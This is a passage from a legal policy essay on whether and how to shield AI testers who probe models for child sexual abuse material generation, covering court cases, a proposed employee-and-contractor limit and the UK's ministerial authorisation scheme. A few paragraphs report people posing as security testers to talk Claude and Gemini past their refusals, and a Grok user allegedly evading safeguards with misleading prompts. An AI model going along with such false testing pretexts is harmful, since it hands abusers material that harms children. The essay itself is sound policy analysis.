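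The burden of proof could then be split, so that the prosecution would have to disprove good faith only if the accused first produced the plan, the log and the reports. Complete records would put an employee in a strong position before any charge, while someone who invented a claim to be testing after an arrest would have none to produce.

### When people have pleaded research

The best-known American case involved a journalist, Lawrence Matthews. In 1995 he made a three-part radio series about child pornography on the internet, and while researching it he told the FBI about a woman who had offered her two children for prostitution. He then became a freelancer, and in the second half of 1996 the FBI documented about 160 photographs of child pornography that he had sent or received online. He said he was researching another story and people involved in child pornography would not talk to him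 unless he sent them images.

Agents searched Matthews's home in December 1996 and found notes on other subjects but none on this one. Matthews said he had given his seven or eight pages of notes to a previous lawyer, but he could not produce them. He had also met an FBI agent that September without mentioning that he was trading images.

The trial judge refused to let a jury hear about Matthews's journalistic motive. Matthews then pleaded guilty to two of the 15 counts and kept his right to appeal. In 2000 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Maryland, upheld the convictions. Motz held that the First Amendment gave him no defence, and that the government had to prove only that he knew what he was sending and receiving, not that he had a bad motive. She was also wary of letting people excuse such material by claiming a good use for it, and wrote that the "mischief that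 could result" was apparent.

Matthews's case shows that claiming to do research offers almost no protection under current federal law, although the case involved photographs of real children and the court based much of its reasoning on the harm to them. The appeals court assumed for the sake of argument that his account was true, so the ruling does not show that he was an impostor. The court also said that the case had at first seemed close.

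His sentencing is a better guide to how a good-faith test might work, because the judge did consider his purpose at that stage. Several journalists testified that his methods were consistent with his earlier work, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. The judge found that Matthews had not shown it was more likely than not that he traded the images solely for journalism, citing the missing notes, his silence towards the FBI and his "clandestine" behaviour. Matthews received 18 months in prison, which the court put on hold during the appeal. If prosecutors had needed to disprove his account beyond reasonable doubt, his awards, his colleagues' testimony and his earlier series might well have raised enough doubt for him to succeed. But an offender with a similar career could have presented much of the same evidence.

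Some American judges have let defendants argue such claims. Motz discussed two lower-court cases from the 1990s in which judges allowed a psychiatrist and an academic to raise research as a defence, but she disagreed with that approach. The rulings did not establish that either man's research was genuine.

English courts have more experience with the question, because English law gives a defence to people who prove they had a "legitimate reason" for possessing or distributing an indecent image of a child. In 2000 the High Court considered the case of Antony Atkins, an academic who had such images on his computer and said they were for research. The court treated whether his reason was legitimate as purely a question of fact, according to *Antony Rowan Atkins v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2000), a summary by the LCCSA, a London solicitors' association. The magistrate had already found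 that Atkins was not doing "honest and straightforward research", so the defence failed despite his academic post.

The Court of Appeal explained the test more fully in a case about a mother who had sent friends a video of a small child being abused. She said she wanted to warn them that such abuse also happened in Britain. Lord Justice Haddon-Cave (2019), in *Toure, R v*, approved the trial judge's instructions, which divided the defence into two questions. The jury first had to decide whether she was telling the truth about her reason. If she was, they had to decide whether that reason was legitimate by society's standards, regardless of whether she believed it was.

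The jury convicted her. Juries don't give reasons, so they may have disbelieved her, or believed her and disapproved. She received a conditional discharge, meaning she would not be punished unless she offended again within 12 months, but she had to register with the police for a year. A US judge would have had to sentence her to at least five years in prison for distribution.

The trial judge told the jury, by way of example, that a student writing a doctoral thesis on child abuse might have a legitimate reason to keep images, while somebody with no university or course who was "just sort of interested" might not. This is sensible, but it can unintentionally turn a test of purpose into a test of status. An academic post makes a claim of research easier to believe, so a self-taught researcher may struggle to convince a jury while a dishonest professor does so easily.

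The English defence covers possessing and distributing images but not making them, which is what an AI tester does. A separate, narrower defence covers some people who have to make copies for work such as detecting crime. A memorandum from the CPS, the prosecution service for England and Wales, lists factors that help prosecutors decide such cases, so that people aren't afraid to report images. Its existence suggests that police and prosecutors can distinguish many genuine professionals from other people before a trial, although most of those professionals come across images that already exist.

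### Impostors in other settings

Criminals exploit legal exceptions by posing as the people the exceptions were meant for. US law allows online companies to give police some user data without a court order in an emergency, such as a threat to someone's life. In 2022 Bloomberg reported that Apple and Meta had handed over customers' details in response to forged emergency requests, and that criminals had used data from such requests to sexually extort minors. The FBI warned companies in November 2024 that criminals were sending fraudulent requests from hacked government email accounts.

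These frauds show that impostors can fool even large companies with legal departments, and that a rule meant to protect people can help someone hurt children. They are good evidence about the risk of impostors deceiving a company into granting access, but much weaker evidence about impostors in court, because the criminals wanted private data, not immunity. That data was also hard to get any other way, which isn't true of AI-generated CSAM for most people who want it.

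Developers have also reported people lying to models about testing. In November 2025, Anthropic said that a hacking group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had convinced its Claude model that it was doing defensive tests for a legitimate cybersecurity firm. The same month, Google reported that some users had posed as cybersecurity researchers to get its Gemini model to answer questions it would otherwise refuse. The pretext works on some models, but it gave the hackers no legal protection, and the reports concerned computer crime.

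A case against a Grok user is closer in subject, but it may not have involved posing as a tester. In July 2026 xAI sued a South Carolina man, alleging that he had opened several accounts and used "misleading prompts" to get around Grok's safeguards and generate CSAM, according to Quartz (2026). If the allegations are true, he misled the model without the help of any exemption, and doing so did not protect him from being arrested in February.

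### Why would an offender bother?

Supporters of a safe harbour can reply that offenders gain little from it because they already have what they need. Many AI-generated abuse images come from open-source models, according to Mithani, and people can run these models offline on their own computers. Ó Ciardha and colleagues add that versions without safeguards are widely available, and that no central authority can restrict a model once somebody has downloaded it. An offender with such a model has no reason to apply for a job, invent a company or write to a developer.

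Hosted models are riskier for offenders. PetaPixel's *xAI Sues Man for Using Grok to Create CSAM Deepfakes* (2026) cites xAI's claim that it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to NCMEC during 2026. xAI has an interest in looking strict, and the figures don't show how many users it missed. Still, an offender who wants secrecy has good reason to avoid a service that keeps records, and even more reason not to tell its owner that they intend to make CSAM.

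The argument that a defence invites scrutiny is convincing for most of the routes. It doesn't work against someone who uses an open model in private, attracts no scrutiny, and doesn't claim to have been testing until the police arrive. The argument assumes that testers have to do something visible before or soon after the test, and an exemption based on good faith alone doesn't require that.

A loose exemption might also affect people who haven't offended yet. Ó Ciardha and colleagues suggest that some people with a sexual interest in children who might otherwise avoid offending may offend because synthetic material seems safe or legal to them. An exemption that anyone could claim might strengthen that impression, even if few such claims would succeed in court. This is speculative, and publicity about convictions would weaken the impression.

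False claims of testing would hamper prosecutions even if juries rejected them. Investigators would have to examine each supposed test plan, and prosecutors might offer a lighter sentence to avoid contesting the claim. Requiring records made at the time of the test would eliminate most of these claims early.

Nobody has had much opportunity to abuse a testing exemption so far. The Arkansas exemption dates only from April 2025, and the UK defence isn't yet in operation. Mithani's article gave no example of abuse, but a shortage of known cases would be weak evidence of safety even if the exemptions were older, because the records would show a successful impostor as a tester and might not distinguish an unsuccessful one from other defendants with unconvincing excuses.

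## Would limiting protection to a developer's employees and contractors work?

Pfefferkorn suggested to Mithani that impostors could be kept out by looking at whom testers work for instead of why they ran the test. Only people employed by a particular company or under contract with it would get immunity. The article doesn't specify which companies would count, what kind of contract would be enough, or whether the test would have to be part of the person's job. Whether the limit would work depends mostly on those details.

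The main advantage of limiting protection to employees and contractors is that a court can check whether the tester had a contract before the test, rather than guess what the tester was thinking. The court can read the contract, question whoever signed it for the company, and compare it with payroll and tax records that the tester didn't write.

Under a good-faith test, the jury had to decide whether to believe the freelance programmer with 300 illegal images, a one-page test plan and an unfinished spreadsheet. Under Pfefferkorn's limit, the prosecutor only has to establish whether a developer hired him, and none did. Juries would also convict an honest tester with the same evidence, as they would if the accused had to prove good faith. But under Pfefferkorn's limit, honest testers could know this in advance and either find a developer to hire them or not run the test.

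### Which impostors would it stop?

Limiting protection to a developer's employees and contractors works best against a stranger who claims after an arrest to have been testing. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home would have needed a developer's signature before generating the first image, and very few offenders could get one. A legal test of good faith handles this kind of misuse worst, so stopping it is a major advantage of the limit.

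The limit does much less against someone who deceives a company, and it could make deception more rewarding. Today an impostor who fools a developer gets access to a model. Under the limit, an impostor who talks their way into a contract would also be protected from prosecution. Congress could deny protection to anyone who got the contract by lying about who they are or whom they represent, but the impostor would still have the images until somebody found out.

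A dishonest employee is a worse problem still, because they really do meet the condition. If protection depended only on job status, they would keep it even if police found messages in which they boasted about their real motive. An exemption therefore needs a purpose condition like the one in Arkansas, so that prosecutors can use proof of a bad motive in the rare cases where they have it.

Whether the limit stops a shell company depends on the definition of "developer". The limit has no effect on people who tell a model that they are testers, because the model can't check their contracts.

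In practice, the limit makes the people who hire staff and sign contracts responsible for much of the screening that juries would otherwise do to keep offenders out. Unlike a jury, they can call a former employer and watch how someone works. But they also want the test finished before the launch date, which gives them a reason to rush the screening.

### A contract for what?

Read literally, "a contract" could cover almost anybody, because everyone who opens a chatbot account accepts terms of service, which are usually a contract with the company. Those terms normally forbid making CSAM, so an offender would struggle to rely on them, but a statute should rule out that argument.

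Bug bounties are harder to handle because the company publicly offers to pay people who find flaws in its product. Under ordinary contract law, a person can sometimes accept a public offer by doing what it asks, so an offender might argue that running the test at home created a contract. To prevent this, the exemption should require a signed agreement that names the tester or their employer and specifically covers testing for illegal output.

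The same literal reading would exclude people whom the limit should include. When a developer hires a red-teaming firm, the specialist who types the requests has a contract with the firm, not with the developer. The law would have to cover a contractor's employees expressly. It would also have to specify whether protection continues if the firm passes the work to another firm, which finds its testers through a staffing agency. By then the developer may not know who is making illegal images with its model. A sensible rule would cover subcontracted testers only if the developer had approved each of them by name.

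The exemption should apply only from the day the agreement is signed, because companies often sign an agreement in April and make it "effective" from March. Suppose a freelancer generates illegal images in March, learns in April that the police are asking questions, and persuades a friend at a small AI company to sign an agreement effective from 1 March. A court that looked only at the effective date would protect him. There should also be evidence of the signing date that neither side can alter, such as a notice sent to a public body before the test.

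A strict date rule could also catch honest people. If a contractor's agreement expired on a Friday and the company renewed it the following Wednesday, tests run on the Monday in between would be crimes. Legislators could allow a short grace period for renewals, but that wouldn't help the freelancer, who had nothing to renew.

### Which companies count as developers?

Under a loose definition of "developer", an offender who adapts a downloaded model could qualify for protection by registering a company and making himself its employee or contractor. Legislators could try to exclude him by requiring developers to be above a certain size, to deploy their models publicly or to be registered.

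A size test is the hardest to fake. Roll Call describes a federal bill, the Great American AI Act, that would impose safety duties on developers with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. No offender working alone will reach that figure, but the test would also exclude most small companies, and even a well-funded laboratory that hasn't sold anything yet. Revenue is a reasonable way to identify the companies that build the most powerful models, but it's a poor guide to which models can produce CSAM, because a small image model may be able to do so.

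The PROACTIV AI Data Act, the bill on screening training data, defines a developer as someone who designs, codes or produces an AI system and makes it "commercially available, whether for profit or not". If a safe harbour used this definition, it would leave out a company that hasn't launched its model, even though the best time to find a fault is before launch. It might also protect an offender who adapts a model and uploads it to a hosting site for free. congress.wiki lists hobbyists among the people whom the bill's broad definitions could affect. That breadth does little harm in a bill about cleaning datasets, but it would matter much more if being a developer allowed someone to make illegal images.

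A registration test would require a company to tell a public body who it is, what it builds and who is responsible for testing. Almost every genuine company could meet it, including small ones and those that haven't launched. An offender could register too, but he would have to give the authorities his name and address and tell them that he plans to generate CSAM, which most offenders would want to avoid.

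| Definition of developer | Large company with a public chatbot | Start-up before launch | Small company that publishes models for download | Offender with a company in name only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue over $500 million | Included | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Has made a model publicly available | Included | Excluded | Included | Included if he uploads a model |
| Has registered | Included | Included | Included | Included if he registers |

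Registration looks like the best of these options if the law also requires that the person who assigns a test be different from the person who runs it. An offender then couldn't qualify by setting up a one-man company, because he would need an accomplice willing to sign their name to the assignment. Genuine developers who work alone would also need a partner, but they are few, and they could instead ask a larger company to run the test.

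The definition should probably include websites that host other people's models, since these sites have to decide whether a model is safe to offer. The PROACTIV bill's framework leaves out companies that only deploy someone else's system. A testing exemption that copied this approach would stop a host from checking a model whose maker had disappeared.

### Testers who don't fit neatly

According to Pixel Envy, AI companies often outsource this work to developing countries. A US exemption would not protect a worker in Kenya from Kenyan law, and US police would find it harder to investigate if the worker were dishonest. Sending an image between the two countries might also break the law in both. Legislators could limit the exemption to testers in the United States and leave overseas teams to run tests with lawful output. This would be inconvenient for a company whose safety team is in London,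 though the company might qualify separately under the UK scheme once that is operating.

Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks through a website, should almost certainly be excluded. Their agreement is often with the website rather than the developer, which may know them only by a user number. Offering tasks on such a website that involved lawfully generating CSAM would attract people who want the material. Companies would lose little by excluding crowd workers, because software can generate large numbers of requests and a few trained employees can check a sample of the results.

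Another problem is that, if employment were enough to qualify, the exemption would protect employees who test outside their assigned work. Suppose an engineer on a company's billing team reads about a weakness in its image model and tries it out at home. She may be right about the weakness, but an exemption that protected her would protect every employee of a company with thousands of staff, and an employee with a sexual motive could give the same explanation. It would be better to require her to report her suspicion to the testing team and let them run the test.

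A member of that team who goes slightly too far should be treated differently. If she is assigned to test one version of a model and accidentally tests the next, her manager should handle the mistake, and she should not face prison. The law could protect tests that the tester reasonably believed were within the assignment.

The limit would also cause problems for Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit whose engineers know a great deal about how offenders use these models. They could test a company's image model under a contract with that company, which would remove much of the uncertainty that now holds them back. Without a contract, their position would depend on the law's exact wording. If the law protected employees of "a developer", Thorn might qualify to test anybody's model because it builds machine-learning models of its own, but so might a company that wanted to embarrass a rival. If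 the law protected only employees of the developer whose model was being tested, Thorn would need that developer's agreement every time.

The narrower wording is safer, because the developer controls the model and can usually repair it. But some developers would refuse, and the makers of a model that people downloaded years ago may be anonymous or out of business. The limit would then leave nobody who could sign. (The wider loss of independent scrutiny is a subject of its own.)

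### How Congress has protected people by role

Congress has already linked legal protection to a role or a contract. U.S. Congress' *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), or the REPORT Act, protects vendors that NCMEC hires to help handle reports of CSAM. The Safe Cloud Storage Act extends the idea to cloud companies that store CSAM for police and prosecutors. The president signed that act into law on 2 December 2026, according to the White House's *Congressional Bills H.R. 2302, H.R. 2400, H.R. 5254, H.R. 7834* (2026). The PROACTIV bill, still a proposal, would offer weaker protection.

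In May, the U.S. Senate passed a version of the Safe Cloud Storage Act with nearly the same main terms as the House Judiciary Committee's July *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7834* (2026).

| | REPORT Act | Safe Cloud Storage Act | PROACTIV bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible | A vendor that NCMEC has hired and designated | A cloud company that a police or prosecution agency has hired | Developers and data collectors that follow NIST's framework |
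| What it blocks | Civil claims and criminal charges, federal and state | Civil claims and criminal charges, federal and state | Lawsuits, but probably not criminal charges |
| Security duties | NIST's cybersecurity framework, encryption, minimal staff access, a yearly independent audit | The same, plus a list of staff who have had access and storage in the US | None listed |
| What ends protection | Negligence, recklessness, malice, intentional misconduct or an unrelated purpose | The same | Gross negligence, recklessness, malice, intentional misconduct or sexual exploitation of a child under section 2251 |

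These laws are encouraging for supporters of Pfefferkorn's limit, because Congress is evidently willing to protect companies that handle CSAM if a contract defines their job. The Safe Cloud Storage Act mainly relieves private companies of a legal risk, yet it passed the House by voice vote and the Senate by unanimous consent, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Safe Cloud Storage Act's “Approved Vendors” Are Approved by Nobody* (2026). But those companies store existing images for the police, and none of these laws allows anyone to create new ones.

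Pfefferkorn's limit also differs from the vendor protections in who chooses the people protected. NCMEC and police forces choose their own vendors. Representative Laurel Lee's office calls the cloud companies "vetted", while Bureaucracy Times objects that no government body certifies them and that a contract and a letter are enough. Both descriptions are partly right, because the vetting is whatever the police force does before it signs, which may be thorough in a large force and minimal in a small town. Under Pfefferkorn's limit, no police force would be party to the contract. The company that wanted a test done would choose the tester, and both would benefit from the immunity. A contract between them is therefore weaker evidence that the tester is trustworthy than a contract with NCMEC would be.

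Security rules can't make up for all of this, because a tester normally has to look at some of the images to know whether the test succeeded. A cloud company, by contrast, rarely needs to look at the evidence it stores, and its staff may open the files only for technical support and with the agency's consent.

### What to copy, and what to change

Some federal protections cover a company without mentioning its employees, a gap that would matter more for testers than it does for storage companies. In Counsel Stack's *18 U.S.C. § 2258B*, the protection for online companies that report CSAM extends to "any director, officer, employee, or agent". The part that the REPORT Act added for NCMEC's vendors mentions only the vendor, and both chambers' texts of the Safe Cloud Storage Act do the same. A prosecutor is unlikely to charge a technician for looking after a police archive. But a testing law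 would exist largely because employees fear prison, so it should copy the older wording, including "agent", which would help to cover contractors.

The rules on losing protection also need to change. NCMEC's vendors lose it for ordinary negligence, but online companies that report CSAM don't, and neither does NCMEC itself, according to the statute's text on Lexaris. If a testing law used the vendors' rule, an engineer who carelessly left a folder unlocked could lose the exemption and face at least five years in prison for making the images inside it. For negligence, the company should be fined or barred from running more tests, while the engineer should lose protection only for deliberate or reckless misconduct. The law should also say that making an image in an assigned test isn't itself "intentional misconduct".

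Legislators must also decide whether to make the security rules part of the definition of who qualifies. In the Senate's version of the Safe Cloud Storage Act, a company is an "approved vendor" only if it complies with them, so one that missed its yearly audit might stop being an approved vendor and lose its immunity altogether. The House committee's version lists the rules as separate duties, so the company would keep its status, although a court might still find that it had been negligent. The final law covers intimate images of minors, which the Senate added and the committee's version lacked, so it may follow the Senate on this point too.

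Automatic loss of protection is easier to accept when the only consequence is a lawsuit. The RISE Act is a bill that would protect AI developers from some civil claims when professionals such as doctors use their products. According to Congress Docket, a developer would lose that immunity if it didn't update its documents within 30 days of a new version or a newly discovered fault that later caused harm. That is a fair way to make a company keep its documents current, but whether an engineer has committed a felony should not depend on such a rule, especially since the engineer may have no control over the documents.

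The REPORT Act protects a specified list of people who report images of a child on the child's behalf, such as a parent, a court-appointed guardian or a lawyer. It excludes anyone who took part in producing the abuse, because Congress recognised that a parent can also be the abuser. This exclusion is well worth copying in a testing law, since a developer's employee may also be an offender. The law could exclude anyone who keeps images for themselves or shares them outside the test.

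### Checks inside the company

A contract alone does little against insiders, so the limit would need supporting checks. The simplest is a written assignment stating which model to test, on which dates, and who will receive the results. This would stop the billing engineer from claiming that her evening experiment was work, and make it harder to pass off a contract signed after the fact. It would not stop someone who asks for the assignment because they want to see the images.

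The company should also name its testers before they start. The Safe Cloud Storage Act requires a list of employees who have obtained access, which helps with a later investigation. A list made beforehand would also establish who is eligible and let the developer reject an unknown subcontractor. Both chambers' versions of the Act require a cloud company to send the Justice Department a letter within 30 days of signing a contract, giving its name, a contact, the agency that hired it and the length of the contract. A testing law could require a similar letter before the first test. Otherwise an impostor could generate images for a month and send the letter only if the police investigated.

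Background screening would catch some people who deceive a company or get hired in order to offend. Checking identity documents and calling the supposed employer on a number that the applicant didn't provide should expose many people who pretend to represent a research group. A criminal record check would miss offenders who have never been convicted, but it's still worth doing, because a company that gave this job to a convicted sex offender without checking would have no excuse.

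Requiring company-controlled equipment probably helps most against a dishonest employee. If the exemption covers only images on computers that the developer controls, and those computers block copying, then illegal images on a home laptop are never part of a lawful test. Police and prosecutors would have a simple rule to apply, and an employee couldn't claim that a private collection was unfinished work. The rule would prevent employees from testing at home on a personal machine, but that seems a minor drawback.

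Logs help only if the tester can't edit them and somebody else reads them. A colleague could notice that a test planned for 200 requests had grown to 5,000, or that one person opened far more images than the job required. A company that is really one person has no such colleague, which is another reason to require at least two people.

Together, these checks might cost more than a small developer wants to spend, especially if the law also required a yearly independent audit. Small developers could share a testing firm that already meets the requirements, if the law protects the firm's employees.

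An employee with a sexual motive who followed every rule would see only images that the company had decided to make anyway, and couldn't take any home. That possibility is ugly, but much less dangerous than an exemption that anyone could claim after an arrest.

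## What changes if the government must authorise each tester in advance?

Pfefferkorn's limit would let companies choose the testers, whereas the United Kingdom has given that choice to a minister. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give a defence to people the minister has authorised to test technology. Section 112 lists the offences the defence can cover. Both sections came into force on 29 June 2026.

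Section 111 doesn't protect anyone yet, because it only lets ministers make regulations. As of early December 2026, they don't appear to have made any, published a draft, opened a consultation or named an authorised tester. Officials may be working on a draft in private, but for now an engineer in London who generates an illegal image during a test is in the same legal position as before the Act.

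### What the Act covers

The Act defines testing by its purpose, which is to find out whether someone made or adapted a technology to create "prohibited material", or whether the technology can create it. An investigator could therefore examine a tool from a dark-web forum, and a company could test an ordinary image model before launch. The definition includes activities "in connection with" a test, which should cover storing an image and showing it to the colleague who will fix the model. It may not cover using the images to train a filter, because that goes beyond finding out what the model can do.

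Such loose wording would be dangerous in an exemption that anybody could claim, but it's less worrying here because ministers can attach conditions to each authorisation.

Prohibited material is anything that can give rise to an offence listed in section 112. The government originally planned a defence for CSAM testing only. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, the minister, Lord Hanson (2025), explained that the later version would also cover extreme pornography, intimate images made or shared without consent, and advice on grooming. The table summarises the list for England and Wales.

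| Material | Conduct that the defence could cover |
|---|---|
| Indecent photographs of children, including realistic fakes | Making, sharing and possessing |
| Other prohibited images of children, such as drawings | Possessing |
| Tools for creating child sexual abuse images | Making, adapting, possessing and supplying |
| Guides to abusing children | Possessing |
| Extreme pornography | Possessing |
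| Pornography showing strangulation or suffocation | Possessing and publishing |
| Intimate images | Sharing, creating fakes of adults and requesting such fakes |
| Obscene articles and indecent messages | Publishing articles and sending messages over a public network |

This breadth makes sense because one product can fail in several of these ways. Most of the images that caused the Grok scandal showed adults. The offence of sending indecent messages matters to anyone who tests a model over the internet, and the offence of requesting a fake intimate image covers the prompt as well as the resulting picture. The list omits attempts to make an image of a child, so the regulations should make clear that the defence covers those too.

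The list has other gaps. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) introduces police guidance on new offences that cover "nudification" tools, none of which is on the list. A tester who modified a model to see whether it could undress adults in images might commit one of these offences. Ministers couldn't offer a defence under section 111 until they added the offence to the list, which section 112 lets them do by regulations. The Northern Irish list contains no intimate-image offences, so the same authorisation may protect a tester less in Belfast than in London.

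### What ministers still have to decide

Most of the scheme will depend on the regulations.

| Question | Already in the Act | Still to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Who can qualify? | Anyone the Secretary of State authorises | The criteria, and whether authorising an organisation protects its staff |
| What must testers do? | Ministers may set conditions for everyone or case by case | Rules on storing, logging, reporting and deleting images |
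| Can testers lose authorisation? | Ministers may provide for changing, suspending or withdrawing it | The grounds, the notice period and any right of appeal |
| What happens after a breach? | Ministers may create offences punishable by a fine | Whether the tester also loses the defence |
| Who pays? | Ministers may charge fees to recover costs | The amounts, and any discounts |
| Who has the burden of proof? | Nothing | Whether the accused must prove authorisation or the prosecution must disprove it |

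Protecting staff is probably the most urgent of these. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet refers to permitting "relevant organisations". If the regulations mentioned only the organisation, they would repeat the ambiguity in the Arkansas law.

The rules on breaches need as much care. Suppose an authorised engineer forgets to log one image. If the defence requires her to follow every condition, she loses her defence to a charge of making that image, which carries up to ten years in prison in England. If the defence requires only that she had authorisation and was carrying out a test, ministers could fine her employer for the missing entry without punishing her. The Act permits either design. The more lenient one still wouldn't protect somebody who took images home to keep, because that isn't testing.

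### Why the government wants to decide case by case

Both Houses of Parliament must approve a draft of the regulations, but they won't vote on individual testers. The bill originally provided for tests by the Secretary of State or by a person specified in the regulations, so adding a tester could have required new regulations. Under the final version, the Secretary of State can authorise a tester without new regulations.

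The UK government argued that the list of testers would change over time, and that a slow process could leave a period when nobody could test a dangerous tool. It expected the conditions to be technical and to need updating as AI changed. It called choosing a tester and setting the conditions "essentially a contractual or regulatory process".

These are good reasons for keeping names and technical details out of legislation, but they don't explain why the Act contains no criteria. Section 111 has no test of who is suitable, no deadline for a decision and no duty to publish a list of testers. It also doesn't mention appeals, whereas section 110 does for a similar power on age and consent checks for pornography. A rejected applicant could ask a court to review the decision, but the court would mainly consider whether the minister had acted lawfully, not whether the applicant would make a good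 tester.

Ministers may create an offence for breaching the safety conditions because the government is worried about authorised testers who break them. In November 2025 the government was still exploring alternatives, so the power seems to be a fallback. That is reasonable as long as testers know the rules before they start.

The Scottish Parliament could have created a testing defence itself, so one of its committees asked the UK and Scottish governments why only the UK Secretary of State should have the power to create one in Scotland. According to the Scottish Parliament's *Third supplementary Legislative Consent Memorandum for the Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), the committee also asked whether the governments had considered giving Scottish ministers the power or requiring their consent. The Act only requires the Secretary of State to consult Scottish ministers.

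The Scottish government replied that a single decision-maker for the whole UK would be more consistent, and that a separate Scottish power could delay approval for organisations based in Scotland. The UK government added that different criteria or safeguards could create legal uncertainty for testers. It rejected a consent requirement because the defence had to remain "operationally responsive". That answer is unconvincing because Scottish ministers would have consented to the regulations, not to each authorisation, so the requirement needn't have slowed the approval of testers.

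The committee pointed out that governments can also achieve consistency by coordinating separate legislation. It noted that the replies didn't expressly mention the Scottish Parliament's role in scrutinising the regulations, but the Scottish government promised to write to the relevant committee when ministers use the powers. The Scottish Parliament committee was content with the powers in principle, and left another committee to consider whether regulations on this subject should come before the Scottish Parliament.

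A single scheme is better for testers because one authorisation could protect them in all three of the UK's legal systems. A company that meets the Arkansas exemption may still be liable under federal law or the laws of the other 49 states.

### Deceiving an official instead of a jury

Prior authorisation makes it easy to deal with someone who first claims after an arrest that they were testing. The police can ask the department that issues authorisations whether the freelance programmer with 300 illegal images has one. If he doesn't, he can't use this defence, however sincere he is.

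An impostor would have to deceive officials before generating any images. This is harder than raising a doubt in court, because officials can refuse anyone they aren't sure about. Juries trying the 100 defendants with identical evidence would either convict 40 honest testers or acquit 60 offenders. If the same 100 people had applied for authorisation, officials could have refused them all. The 40 honest applicants would have lost a research project instead of their liberty, and could have applied again with better evidence.

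Officials can also check criminal records, inspect premises and speak to referees. Like registration, having to apply would probably deter many offenders.

But vetting can fail, as it did when Apple and Meta gave customers' details to criminals who had forged emergency requests. An impostor who got through would have official permission to make illegal images. Ministers may provide for withdrawing an authorisation, but withdrawal might affect only later tests. The regulations should therefore deny the defence to anyone who obtained authorisation by lying, even for tests done before it was withdrawn.

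A dishonest employee of an authorised company remains a problem. If ministers authorise organisations rather than individuals, employers will still do most of the screening, as they would under a contract-based exemption. Ministers could make the same internal checks a condition of authorisation. They could also send inspectors, which a company's customers and contractors can't do.

A public register of authorised organisations would make it harder to deceive developers. If somebody asked for an unfiltered model on behalf of a research group, the developer could look up the group and call it on a published number. The register needn't include the names of individual testers, who might otherwise face harassment.

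### A separate defence based on purpose

The Act also contains a defence that doesn't require authorisation. Section 72 makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a CSA image generator, punishable by up to five years in prison. It adds the offence to the Sexual Offences Act 2003 as section 46A, and the defences as section 46B. One defence protects people who prove that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings, anywhere in the world. Others protect the intelligence agencies, and people who work for Ofcom or assist it with online safety.

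The crime-prevention defence is close to a good-faith test. An offender with a generator on his laptop could claim he was studying it to protect children, but he would have to prove this, which would be difficult without records or anyone to vouch for him. The defence also covers only the tool, so he would need a separate defence for any images he had made with it. England's existing crime-prevention defence for making such images is stricter, because the accused must prove that making them was necessary.

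Honest testers might need section 46B as well. The government's factsheet assures AI developers that the new offence targets people who optimise models to create CSAM, but a tester might do this deliberately to learn how easily offenders could. A written test plan would help her prove her purpose, though a court would also have to accept that making a product safer counts as preventing crime. Company officers who consent to the offence also commit it, and a British company can't avoid liability by doing the work abroad.

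Section 46B wasn't in force in late August 2026, and it's unclear whether ministers have brought it into force since. Powell's *MOJ circular* reported in November that four other sections of the Act were in force, but it concerned different offences and doesn't show whether section 46B is in force. If the new offence takes effect before ministers make regulations under section 111, organisations that examine these tools may have only the purpose-based defence.

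### Should testing be compulsory?

An authorisation scheme helps companies that want to test, but a careless company won't apply. The Internet Watch Foundation and the NSPCC, a British children's charity, have both made this complaint, and the NSPCC wants testing to be mandatory for AI developers. The Grok episode supports their complaint, because xAI seems to have had little interest even in tests it could lawfully have run.

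Section 111 lets ministers create defences but not duties to test, so they would need another law to require testing. They would also have to bring the defence into operation first, since it would be absurd to require a company to run a test that is still a crime.

Requiring every developer to try to generate CSAM would go too far. It would expose more people to abuse images, including many people at small companies with no experience of handling such material. It would also put officials under pressure to approve many testers quickly, which would help impostors get approved.

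A narrower duty would be better. The law could require developers of image models to show that they had assessed the risk, starting with lawful substitutes for direct testing. A direct test would be necessary only if the model failed those checks or allowed adult sexual content, and an authorised specialist could run it. The Internet Watch Foundation would probably get work from such a rule, but its argument is still good.

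Even a narrow duty would be hard to enforce against the anonymous makers of models that people have already downloaded. The government could test some of those models itself, because the Secretary of State can authorise staff in the Home Office or another department. Officials couldn't repair a model they didn't control, but they could warn the websites that host it.

### Delay, cost and political control

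The government published its plan for the wider testing defence on 12 November 2025, and more than a year later nobody appears to have authorisation. Ministers still have to consult the Scottish ministers and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice where the regulations affect devolved law, get Parliament's approval, and vet the applicants. Some care is reasonable before allowing anyone to make CSAM, but the government justified its design partly by the need to authorise testers promptly, and that hasn't happened so far.

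Once the scheme is running, its speed will depend on what each authorisation covers. If an authorisation applied to a single version of a model, a company that updated its model monthly would need a new decision every month. It would be more practical to authorise a tester for a year, limit the kinds of test it may run, and require a brief notice before each test.

Fees could keep smaller organisations out. The UK government expects fees to cover the cost of authorising testers and monitoring whether they comply. Suppose this costs £500,000 a year. Five testers sharing the cost equally would each pay £100,000, which a large AI company could easily afford but many charities couldn't. With 50 testers, each would pay £10,000. Ministers should probably subsidise nonprofits, which they could do because the Act allows them to charge fees but doesn't require it.

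Political control is harder to deal with. Ministers have a strong incentive to refuse anyone unusual, because they will face a scandal if they authorise an offender, while few people will notice if they turn away a good researcher. They might also favour companies they want to attract to Britain, or withdraw authorisation from a tester whose findings embarrass the government. There's no evidence that ministers plan to do any of this, but the Act does little to prevent it.

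The regulations could reduce the risk by setting out criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal. Ministers could also publish how many applicants they approve and refuse each year, so that Parliament would at least know if they refused nearly everyone.

### Are there similar rules in the EU or Australia?

Neither the EU nor Australia seems to have adopted a defence designed for AI testing, although a short clause in a long criminal code is easy to miss. Both have related rules.

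EU countries write their own criminal offences within the limits of EU law. Germany's Criminal Code exempts people who possess CSAM solely to carry out an agreement with a competent public body, and people who need it for their professional duties. The exemption covers possessing CSAM and passing it to others, but not producing it, so it suits analysts better than testers.

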